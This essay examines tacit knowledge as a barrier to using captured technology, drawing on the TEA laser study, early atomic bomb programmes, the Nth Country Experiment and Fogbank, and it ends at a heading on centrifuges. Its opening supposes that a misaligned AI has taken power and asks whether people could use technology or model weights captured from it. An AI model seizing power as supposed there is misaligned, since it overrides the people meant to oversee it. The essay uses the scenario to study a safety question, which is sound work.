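# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to using captured advanced technology

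## What tacit knowledge is and what can be captured

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. It stays with the people who did the work, so a thief who copies a blueprint or an army that seizes a factory usually does not get it. Sociologists of technology have used the idea to explain why states that had another country's weapon designs still needed years to build the weapons.

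The same idea matters for AI safety. Suppose that a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, had taken power with the help of technology more advanced than anything people had. People trying to regain some control might capture some of that technology, such as a weapon, a production line, design files or a copy of an AI model. If using it takes skill that only the AI has, the capture might gain them little for a long time. Nobody has faced that situation, but people have often seized or stolen technology from more advanced human rivals, and those cases left records. Here, "captor" means anyone who obtains a technology without its makers' cooperation, whether by theft, seizure, leak or illicit purchase.

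### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain. Dennis quotes Polanyi's summary of it, "we can know more than we can tell," in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Polanyi had a political purpose. He thought Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia had endangered the freedom of science, and he opposed the British scientists who wanted the state to plan research. If a scientist's knowledge was too personal for any state to possess, the state should leave scientists alone. This is close to a claim about capture, since a government that took over a laboratory and its papers would still lack part of what its scientists knew.

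Writers on nuclear weapons usually take their more precise definitions from a study by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted as a chapter in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into that form, and perhaps nobody can, so impersonal means alone will not transfer it. Their example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but almost nobody can explain. Parents teach a child to ride by showing them what to do and tolerating mistakes while they slowly learn, rather than by giving a long list of instructions.

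In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the skill behind a scientific procedure can be very specific. Even an experienced laboratory scientist may then need face-to-face teaching or long trial and error to learn it.

People can therefore lose tacit knowledge. Widely copied texts will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but skills decay without practice and can die with the last practitioner. MacKenzie mentions modern archaeologists who believe they have recovered the Stone Age craft of shaping flint. They had the old tools to look at but not sufficient instructions, so they had to learn by doing, and nobody can be sure that they work the stone as Stone Age people did. A captor is in much the same position when he has a design or object but not the skill needed to make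 it. Rediscovering that skill by trial and error is reinvention, which may be no quicker than the original invention.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The definition leaves open how much this matters in practice, which a small civilian example shows better than the bicycle. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), by the British sociologist of science Harry Collins, follows the transversely excited atmospheric pressure (TEA) laser, then a new type, as it spread from a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", to others in North America and Britain. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by running them at higher pressure, but this tends to make the electrical discharge that energises the gas collapse into an arc. Origin solved the problem with pulses too short for an arc to build up, sent across the axis of the laser instead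 of along it. It first ran the device early in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of classification.

The laser's equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have, and someone who had already built one could put the simpler version together in a few days. Success was also easy to recognise, because the beam of a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

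In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. Five were university departments and two were government laboratories, one of them a defence laboratory he calls "Grimbledon". He toured the laboratories and interviewed their members, and later did the same at the North American laboratories the technique had come from. Every laboratory that got a laser working had learned from another that already had one, through visits and telephone calls or because somebody moved between the two. Most of the British groups learned from Grimbledon, but members of a Scottish department had no friends at the English laboratories and learned from Americans they knew. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins traced involved someone going to work or study at the source laboratory.

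Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself. Even after visiting a successful group, visitors often built a laser that did not work, then made more visits and calls. One British laboratory failed to build its own laser and bought one.

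Part of the reason was secrecy. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove that its authors did the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts were subtler with visitors. They answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed. Prisoners questioned about captured technology could withhold information in the same way.

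But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the builders did not fully understand their own machines. One developer said he had four theories of how the device worked, and that they contradicted each other. A man at Origin noticed that another laboratory's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer (inductance is a circuit's opposition to changes in current). People thought this detail insignificant at the time, and he noticed it only because of his earlier experience. A British group told Collins that it had built, as far as its members could tell, an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. They could not explain why the copy didn't work, and they gave up.

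The 2021 Physics Today interview contains Collins's clearest example of a detail that the papers left out. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect to which, but not how far apart they should be. A builder who worked from the diagram naturally stood the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. Builders who had visited a working laboratory copied the awkward metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor close to the electrode.

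Written instructions could also mislead by being too exact. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Collins found that a second British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. He estimates the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

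This is a study of a handful of laboratories, and Collins grants that he chose a field that suited his argument, because the technique was so new that nobody had learned the skills as a student. He also does not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin with the more complicated version of the laser, which suggests that a strong group could have built it independently. A later article gave more help, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American laboratory began by telephoning its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. In the 2021 interview Collins says that nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory with a working laser. The 1974 paper is the safer guide, because it counts telephone calls among the channels and leaves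 room for reinvention.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unwritten

The phrase "has not been, and perhaps cannot be" covers two very different situations, and the difference matters greatly to a captor. Decades after the laser study, Collins admitted in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that his earlier writings had conflated several things, and separated them into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge could be made explicit, but it goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to be told. For example, one sentence about the length of the capacitor lead would have been enough, had anyone known to write it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Collins thinks science could in principle describe it, though the person who has it generally can't. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that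 society. Collins sees no way, given what is now known, to make it explicit. In the description of his 2010 book at Chicago Reference, balancing on a bicycle is somatic, and riding it through traffic is partly collective because it depends on what other road users expect. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but he argues that judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on collective knowledge.

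Relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge usually occur together, and a person who lacks the knowledge cannot tell them apart, because the way to get each seems to be to spend time with someone who has it. But each kind can probably be acquired differently. A captor could gain missing relational knowledge by asking the right question, finding a fuller set of files or running a lucky experiment. Somatic knowledge takes practice. Collective knowledge may take years among the makers, which a captor is unlikely to get and which might not even make sense if the makers are machines.

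Collins now says that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was relational, which weakens the more dramatic reading of his study, that the missing skill could not be put into words. The captor still has a problem, because the people who write an organisation's documents write for colleagues and leave out what colleagues already know. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions the definition and name of the relational kind, and Pinch (2013) doubts some of the empirical examples and what Collins concludes from them. The distinction between knowledge that nobody wrote down and knowledge that nobody could write down still seems sound, and it is the useful part of the scheme for thinking about capture.

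### How equipment takes over a skill

The amount of skill a technology requires also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator developed by Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley in the 1930s. The group published many papers about it, and Lawrence described it in his Nobel lecture, but other laboratories often could not build one without someone who had already worked on one. When Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the decade, decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a company can buy a particle accelerator for industrial uses such as making computer chips.

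The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a stretch of DNA many times, followed the same course. Much of modern biology depends on it, including DNA fingerprinting. At first, each laboratory had one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a standard machine, so a laboratory now needs someone trained on that machine rather than someone taught by the inventor.

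Sociologists call it black-boxing when people build a skill into standard equipment so that users no longer need the skill. This greatly helps a captor who only wants to use the equipment. Someone who steals a PCR machine can copy DNA with it the same week. But he is hardly closer to manufacturing PCR machines, because the makers still need the skill, and he still depends on others for spare parts and chemicals.

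### What a captor holds and what a captor wants

Whether captors can use the technology therefore depends on what they obtained and what they intend to do with it.

A captor may obtain documents, such as drawings, reports or computer code; a working object, such as an aircraft, a bomb or a laser; a production kit, meaning the machines, parts and materials the makers use to produce the object; or people. In the laser study, documents helped least and people helped most, provided that the people had done the work themselves. One laboratory bought a laser and so did not have to build one. The failed "exact copy" shows that someone can have a working example to imitate and still be unable to make another.

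The captor's least demanding aim is to operate the technology as it stands. Maintaining it takes more skill, because faults arise that the manuals don't cover. Adapting it to a new purpose takes some grasp of why it works. To reproduce it, the captor must also master the materials and manufacturing, and to improve it, he must do what the original designers did. Each aim generally requires more skill than the one before, though a good mechanic may be able to maintain the engine of an aircraft he could not fly. Many disagreements about whether stolen technology "worked" for the thief arise because one side means operation and the other means reproduction.

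AI systems fit these distinctions a little awkwardly. The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights, the right software and enough suitable chips can run the model to produce outputs, which engineers call inference. Developers usually surround the model with software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts at a task. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or fit it to a particular job. Inference corresponds to operating a captured machine, and fine-tuning to adapting it. Reproducing or improving the model means training a new one, which requires algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to design and train models. This knowledge is spread over code, documents and people's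 heads. Weights are unusual because a captor can copy them as easily as a document and run them like a machine, and the machine can itself do skilled work. This ability to do skilled work is the main reason to suspect that weights are an exception to the historical pattern.

Any capture, whether of a bomb design or of a model, can be described by what the captor obtained, what skill he lacked, how he made up for it, and how long that took. He may have hired experts, drawn on experience in neighbouring fields, bought equipment or reinvented what was missing.

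### What each attempt costs

Reinventing the missing knowledge can take anywhere from days to decades, and the depth of that knowledge explains only part of the variation. The captor reinvents it by trial and error, so the size of the barrier depends on how many attempts he needs and how much time, money and material each one takes.

As a rough model, if every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, a captor needs 1/*p* attempts on average. With a chance of one in twenty, he needs an average of twenty attempts, which take less than five months at a week each but twenty years at a year each, even though the missing skill is the same. The supply of material also matters, because the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the same odds and material for only three attempts, a captor has about a 14 per cent chance of ever succeeding. Real builders do better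 because they learn from failures, and rich ones run several attempts at once.

Iran's uranium centrifuges, which spin at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, show how much damage a very small gap in knowledge can do. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) describes how a significant number of them lost their balance and, in the words of the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, "turned to powder". The engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges but at first had no idea of the cause. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to unbalance the machines. Fabric gloves solved the problem. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work before finding this out. The gap was relational in Collins's sense, because a single line in a manual would have closed it.

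MacKenzie lists three things that reduce the number of attempts needed to build nuclear weapons, and they apply more widely. A latecomer knows from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is, can draw on skills from related industries, and may find a cruder design that is good enough. Dennis accordingly expects missing skill to slow a weapons programme, with more early failures and higher costs, but not to stop it. A delay can still decide the outcome if the rival uses the time to get further ahead.

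The captor also has to be able to tell whether an attempt has worked. With the laser, he could tell by looking at the wall. Collins had planned to compare the laser with gravitational-wave detectors, but he told Physics Today that the comparison failed because physicists disagreed about whether anyone had a working detector. Trial and error is of little use when people can't agree on whether an attempt has failed. Even with ordinary instruments, other groups can take a very long time to learn to repeat a delicate measurement. Collins (2001) describes Russian measurements on sapphire that Western laboratories repeated only in 1999, about twenty years later, and he attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

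## Copying the first atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the usual example given for the claim that stolen plans are not enough. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb of 1945. The Soviet Union worked from stolen documents, and Britain had scientists who had helped design the original. Both succeeded, but each took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it.

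The standard explanation comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which argues that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. A state that obtains the drawings still has to re-create the skill, so its work looks more like reinvention than copying. The paper also argues that if the nuclear powers stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, they would in a qualified sense have uninvented them.

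In the version reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi use three kinds of evidence: what wartime Los Alamos had to learn, how later designers describe their work, and how the bomb spread to other countries. The spread lets them test whether drawings and ordinary physics are enough to build a bomb. If they are, any state with the nuclear material could build one without much trouble. Otherwise, re-creating the skill should be about as hard as creating it was, and a copy may differ from the original even when its builders want it to be the same.

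### What Los Alamos had to learn

By April 1943, when Robert Serber gave newcomers to Los Alamos five introductory lectures, the physicists had more or less worked out the idea of the bomb. Several of them thought the rest would be easy. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner warned him not to join, saying that the only real difficulty was producing the nuclear explosive. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

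Much of the extra work was engineering. The physicists had expected to buy some parts from the army or navy, but nothing suitable existed, so the laboratory designed its own. It hired an entomologist and other biologists because they knew how to handle very small samples. The team's early work in one unfamiliar branch of physics was too formal and mathematical, and most of the simple physical intuition reportedly came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with immense experience in the field. Oppenheimer's colleagues had planned something like a big university physics department, but the laboratory became a large organisation in which each recruit had a narrow task.

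This shows that the written physics of 1943 was not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. One of the worst setbacks came in 1944, when plutonium from the new reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples physicists had made earlier in cyclotrons, and the laboratory had to abandon one of its planned bombs. The missing knowledge in that case was a fact that anyone could write down once they knew it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that other gaps might have been similar, and that metallurgists and engineers might have filled them with their own explicit knowledge. They think the history suggests otherwise, but they are tentative because the historians they rely on were not asking this question.

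### The Soviet copy

Soviet intelligence knew of the Western research by September 1941, but the Soviet project stayed small until 1945. In June 1945, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Fuchs had worked closely on the design of central parts of that bomb, so his information was about as good as a stolen document can be. But the Soviets still had nobody who had built a bomb, because no Soviet scientist had taken part in the American project and none of its members joined the Soviet effort.

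Later in 1945 Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the papers. They had already begun their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. The first Soviet test came in 1949, four years after Fuchs handed over the papers. Khariton had to explain why he needed as many as 70 people for the new design laboratory, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that Soviet scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

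The engineering seems to have caused more trouble than the physics, because the scientists had little experience of production. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy, and put another senior engineer in charge of the electrical work. So the project got the skills it lacked from Soviet industry and from repeated experiment. The finished bomb differed only slightly from the American one.

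Khariton's remark needs some caution because he led the project to copy a foreign bomb and had an obvious reason to stress how much his own people did. Some of the repeated work was probably also done to check the documents. Few people had seen them and nobody on the project could question their author in person, so a careful team would have redone the calculations even if every necessary skill had been written down.

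The documents also saved the Soviet team a good deal of effort. Together with the Smyth Report, a history of the American project that the US government published in 1945, they showed Khariton's colleagues which approaches had worked. The team was therefore confident enough to pursue fewer approaches in parallel and concentrate on plutonium first, but it still had to carry out every step of the approach it chose.

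### The British copy

Dennis points out that the Soviet and British copies both began with Fuchs. The Soviets had his papers, while the British had Fuchs himself and some twenty others who had worked in different divisions at Los Alamos. In Collins's laser study, success depended on people with direct experience. If the same were true of bombs, Britain should have had a much easier time than the Soviets.

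The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and under an earlier agreement the British had left their written records behind. The returning scientists therefore helped compile "a working manual" from memory, which they hoped would let Britain duplicate the American bomb without repeating all the work. Fuchs was especially helpful. His memory of Los Alamos was outstanding because he had been spying there, and unlike his colleagues, he had taken written material with him.

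Britain's atomic programme needed far more people than first planned. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the first plans, in 1944, were for an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone. The British began work on the bomb in 1947 and tested it in October 1952.

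The former Los Alamos people could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked in principle. Their practical knowledge was patchier, because none of the twenty had taken part in everything that a laboratory of thousands did, and knowing what the finished product should be like was not enough to make it. They knew some convenient tricks for handling plutonium, for example, but their knowledge of its metallurgy was "sketchy". The programme had to develop its own techniques for some of the electrical parts, which the women on the production line then had to practise and perfect. Such problems continued into the last months before the test.

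The British bomb also differed from the American one, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument predicts, but the reason they give for the difference supports their argument less than they suggest. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, so they wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight, but then worried about an accident during that step. In September 1950 William Penney, the head of the project, reluctantly changed the design, and in 1951 the team changed it again. The team made these changes because it had a different view of safety, not because it lacked the skill to copy the original. In changing the design, the British gave up something they badly wanted, the security of building a bomb they knew would work, and they had to do new calculations and trials to make up for it.

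The British team, which had twenty experienced scientists, did not build a bomb faster than the Soviet team, which had documents. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb top priority. In Britain, other parts of the state obstructed the project, especially when it asked them to release skilled staff, and the country had fewer resources to spend on nuclear material. These differences may well have mattered more than the British scientists' experience.

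### France, China and Livermore

The later programmes fit the same broad pattern. The table uses the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi give.

| Programme | Start | First successful test | Years taken | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | People from Los Alamos and a manual written from memory |
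| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | People who had worked on nuclear material, but not on design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training, a reactor and some design data |
| Livermore (second US laboratory) | 1952 | 1955 | 2.5 | Los Alamos's written knowledge and US nuclear material |

China nearly had a bomb to copy. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a prototype, then broke the promise. Soviet weapon designers did come, but the Chinese remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviets withdrew their experts in 1960, the two weapon designers among them left behind poorly shredded papers, and the Chinese got useful data from the pieces. The rest of the work took a national effort by several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants trained in the basics of finding and refining uranium.

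MacKenzie and Spinardi, writing in 1995, acknowledge evidence against a strong version of the thesis. Every foreign programme that had tested a bomb by then seemed to have succeeded at the first attempt. If bomb-making skills were as local and delicate as those of the laser builders, some of those first bombs should have failed.

The first failures at a new laboratory occurred in the United States, where they should have been least likely. In September 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. Its first staff was built around about forty people from Berkeley. Around twenty were physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and few of the group had designed a nuclear weapon. Anyone with the right clearance could read Los Alamos's diagrams and data. However, Los Alamos staff resented criticism from Teller, Livermore's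 founder, and the resulting bad relations made it harder for people from the two laboratories to work together in person.

Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both released far less energy than the designers intended. The first explosion was too weak to bring down the tower under the device. Livermore staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but Los Alamos photographers reached it first. According to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020), the Los Alamos director, Norris Bradbury, asked where the new ideas were, mocking the promise of fresh thinking that had helped get the second laboratory funded. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 yielded less than a tenth of what Livermore expected. Livermore's first successful test came in March 1955.

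Livermore's failures are weak evidence of how a faithful copy would have gone, because the laboratory deliberately chose not to copy Los Alamos. It was trying to improve the technology and was testing unfamiliar materials. The failures do show that people who had read the full written record could still misjudge a new design. Livermore also had American nuclear material and American industry, so a lack of resources or documents does not explain the failures. Writers often cite the case as the clearest proof that documents do not convey skill. Dennis does so, but he relies partly on MacKenzie and Spinardi for these histories, so his article is not independent confirmation.

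The difficulty of replacing the material used in a test probably explains part of the contrast with the foreign programmes. Livermore could draw on a national stock and test again eleven days later. A state that had spent years making its first few kilograms of plutonium could not, so it had good reason to keep working on the parts until it was nearly certain of success. Its lack of skill would then show up as years of preparation rather than as a failed test.

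### Missing skill and missing material

All these programmes except Livermore had to produce their own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, and this was by far the larger job. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. In 1945 the uranium plant at Oak Ridge used more electricity than all of Canada. The Soviet Union had to create such an industry from nothing in a country devastated by the war.

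MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this confuses the evidence. Nobody can say how long the design work would have taken if the material had already been available, and they rule out any conclusion of the form "it takes *x* years to design a bomb". When one group designs the weapon while another makes the material, the total time is roughly that of the longer job. If the Soviet designers needed three years and producing the plutonium took four, the designers' inexperience would not have delayed the bomb. The four years are therefore an upper limit on the delay from missing design skill, and the true figure could be much lower.

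The British team seems to have finished securing its plutonium and building the weapon's components at almost the same time. It solved problems with plutonium supply and with the design and manufacture of components only at the last moment before the 1952 test. Livermore is the only programme in which material was not a constraint. It took two and a half years from its founding to its first success, but its aim was harder than copying.

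Skill and material are not entirely separate obstacles either, because making the material also takes skill. Iraq's programme, which began in the mid-1970s, had a great deal of money and a fairly large technical workforce. It bought much of its equipment, along with relevant computer programs, from Western companies and searched the open literature thoroughly. It still had no bomb when war stopped the programme in 1991, partly because an Israeli air raid ten years earlier had wrecked its reactor and pushed it towards a harder way of getting material. But Iraq also lacked skilled people, and equipment and published knowledge did not make up for their experience. This shortage hampered both the production of uranium and the design of the weapon. Iraq's designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, and had not settled on one.

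By contrast, of the four countries known to have moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb after the United States, three did so faster than the Americans had. The United States had lost time because its early ideas for the weapon seemed as if they might never work, while later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first nuclear weapon than for the next step. This suggests that the first technology a captor tries to master may take the longest, since lessons from it will help with the others.

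### How long it takes to train a designer

The second kind of evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s they used simulation programs, called codes, of 100,000 to a million lines, and some of the world's fastest computers. This software had the best chance of turning the designers' skill into explicit knowledge.

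Weapons designers said that computer codes had not replaced their judgement, by which they meant a feel for which results to trust and which small changes in a weapon would matter. The codes left out important physics and relied on approximations that took experience to choose. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it, and sometimes a code gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

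A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, working beside senior colleagues who reviewed and often rejected his proposals. Few people completed this training. One interviewee put the American total at about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and eighty at the peak around 1976, while another counted about seventy in the late 1980s. Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War. The figures differ partly because there is no clear test for who counts as a good designer.

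Skill mattered in the factories too. According to one account quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, the documentation was never exact enough to guarantee a replica, and workers in the production plants learned to make up for what it lacked. When a part arrived with a scratch or a nick, plant staff often could not tell whether the damage mattered, so they asked the designers. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

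This testimony may be biased, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests in the early 1990s, and designers who said that only experience and testing could keep the weapons reliable were defending their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban also thought tacit knowledge important, and that the computer specialists, who had the most to gain from praising the codes, did not claim that the codes were sufficient.

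They also raise a second difficulty, which it does not address. Almost all of their interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons that leave little margin for error. A first bomb can be big, heavy and inefficient, and its physics allows more room for error. The ten years it took to train an American designer may be a poor guide to how long a newcomer would need to design something crude.

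### Three physicists and a library

The Livermore laboratory had in effect tested that question in the 1960s. National Security Archive (2025) has published newly declassified papers on this "Nth Country Experiment", named after the worry about which country would be next to get the bomb. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon with a militarily significant yield using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined in March 1965 and Pipkorn later left. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took three years of part-time work, or about three person-years in total.

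The rules required the committee supervising the experiment to communicate with the physicists only in writing, so that nobody could convey tacit knowledge through a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise. Collins's laser builders had learned a good deal from such cues by being in the room.

Dobson and Pipkorn chose to design a plutonium bomb because they found the harder problem more interesting, although they acknowledged that they could have finished a uranium bomb much sooner. Two Livermore critics, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than scientific interest. The design was final by the end of 1966, apparently in enough detail for a machine shop to make the parts. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who edited the report on the experiment, told them after their last briefing that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive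 bang". Dobson recalled that its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Three people with no experience and no teacher apparently designed an atomic bomb in three years, though this supposedly takes a decade of apprenticeship. On this evidence, the strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis looks wrong about design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was always access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how.

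It is less certain how well the physicists' design would have worked. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) gives more attention to the critics. Eby and Germain wrote that the laboratory's own detailed calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers, and that their confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein noted in 2012 that nothing in the summary report suggests that anyone but the physicists expected the design to work as planned. The papers that the National Security Archive released in 2025 weaken this objection, because they show Frank telling government audiences that the experiment had succeeded, but they do not eliminate it, because censors have blacked out most of the technical argument on both sides. A bomb can also yield less than its designers predict and still be extremely destructive.

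The three physicists were not ordinary newcomers, either. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had no teacher, but they did have help that a real newcomer would lack. According to Nautilus, when they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back. If so, skilled people supplied answers that a real country would have had to get from its own experiments, with its own instruments and failures.

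The experiment's main limitation is that nobody built the bomb. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had working explosives plants, workshops, a reactor and processing plants, with several hundred people to run them. The Soviet, British and Chinese programmes had most of their trouble with the work that the physicists took for granted. Frank himself did not think the experiment had disposed of the problem. He told his audiences that stolen official blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that most technical people would expect the transfer of "knowledge and understanding" to be much harder.

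The experiment and the histories are compatible if designing a crude bomb and making one are separate tasks. Good physicists can apparently do most of the design work from a library, but making a bomb has always taken a large organisation. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept something close to this, since they say that nothing in their research rules out a crude device built fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts.

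### Uninventing the bomb

Skills can die with the last people who practise them. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore suggest that after a break of perhaps two generations, a state that wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them, even if it still had the old drawings and some surviving bombs. It would face the same problem as a state trying to copy captured weapons.

They claim only that having to relearn the skills would slow rearmament, perhaps enough for other countries to notice it in time. They do not claim that the bomb would be gone for good, since people would still know that it was possible, and some of the skill would survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work.

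The United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958. Retired staff recalled that people came to rely more on their calculations and that, as experienced colleagues left, younger staff trusted the calculations most. When testing resumed, one test showed that the designers had been overconfident and had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The retired staff thought that the laboratories had since come to understand this problem.

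The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the larger version of the experiment is now more than thirty years old. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes how the laboratories have tried to preserve the skill. They received supercomputers, kept the right to run underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and used both to train a new generation. Senior managers there still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied the weapons laboratories, found that even a new glue in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team that was no longer sure what mattered. Without a full test, nobody can show whether the new experts' judgement is as good as their teachers'.

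Production skill is easier to check, because a factory's ability to make the material can be tested directly. The best-known case is Fogbank, a code-named material that the United States needed to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records when it last produced the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production experience had since retired or left. The auditors put the consequences at $69 million in extra costs and a delay of at least a year.

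Fogbank is good evidence that a rich and competent organisation can forget how to make its own product in about twenty years. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the records were also thin, and better notes might have saved much of the time. The loss was also temporary, and a year's delay is far less than reinventing a whole weapon would take.

The sociologist Benjamin Sims argues that the skill needed to make a nuclear weapon is spread over many specialties, none of which could make one alone. He proposes this as a correction to MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of uninvention, which tends to treat the essential skill as belonging to a few dozen designers and dying with them. Combining the specialists' work takes a further skill, which Sims calls transactional, of knowing what to ask people in other fields and how far to rely on their answers. He also thinks the knowledge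 changes as conditions change, so the laboratories may lose one way of working while they develop another. A designer in 2020 who had never seen a nuclear test might know less than his predecessors about explosions and more about how weapons age.

This makes much of the older evidence clearer. The monthly flow of questions about scratched parts was transactional work, and so was Dukhov's job of joining Soviet physicists to Soviet factories. The twenty British scientists came home with pieces of many specialties but without the organisation that had connected them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that a country giving up its weapons for good would have to take apart the whole network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings that sustains them. He treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of that process. By the same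 reasoning, a captor who seizes the best designer as well as the drawings would still have to build most of an organisation to reproduce the weapon.

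## Bought and stolen uranium centrifuges

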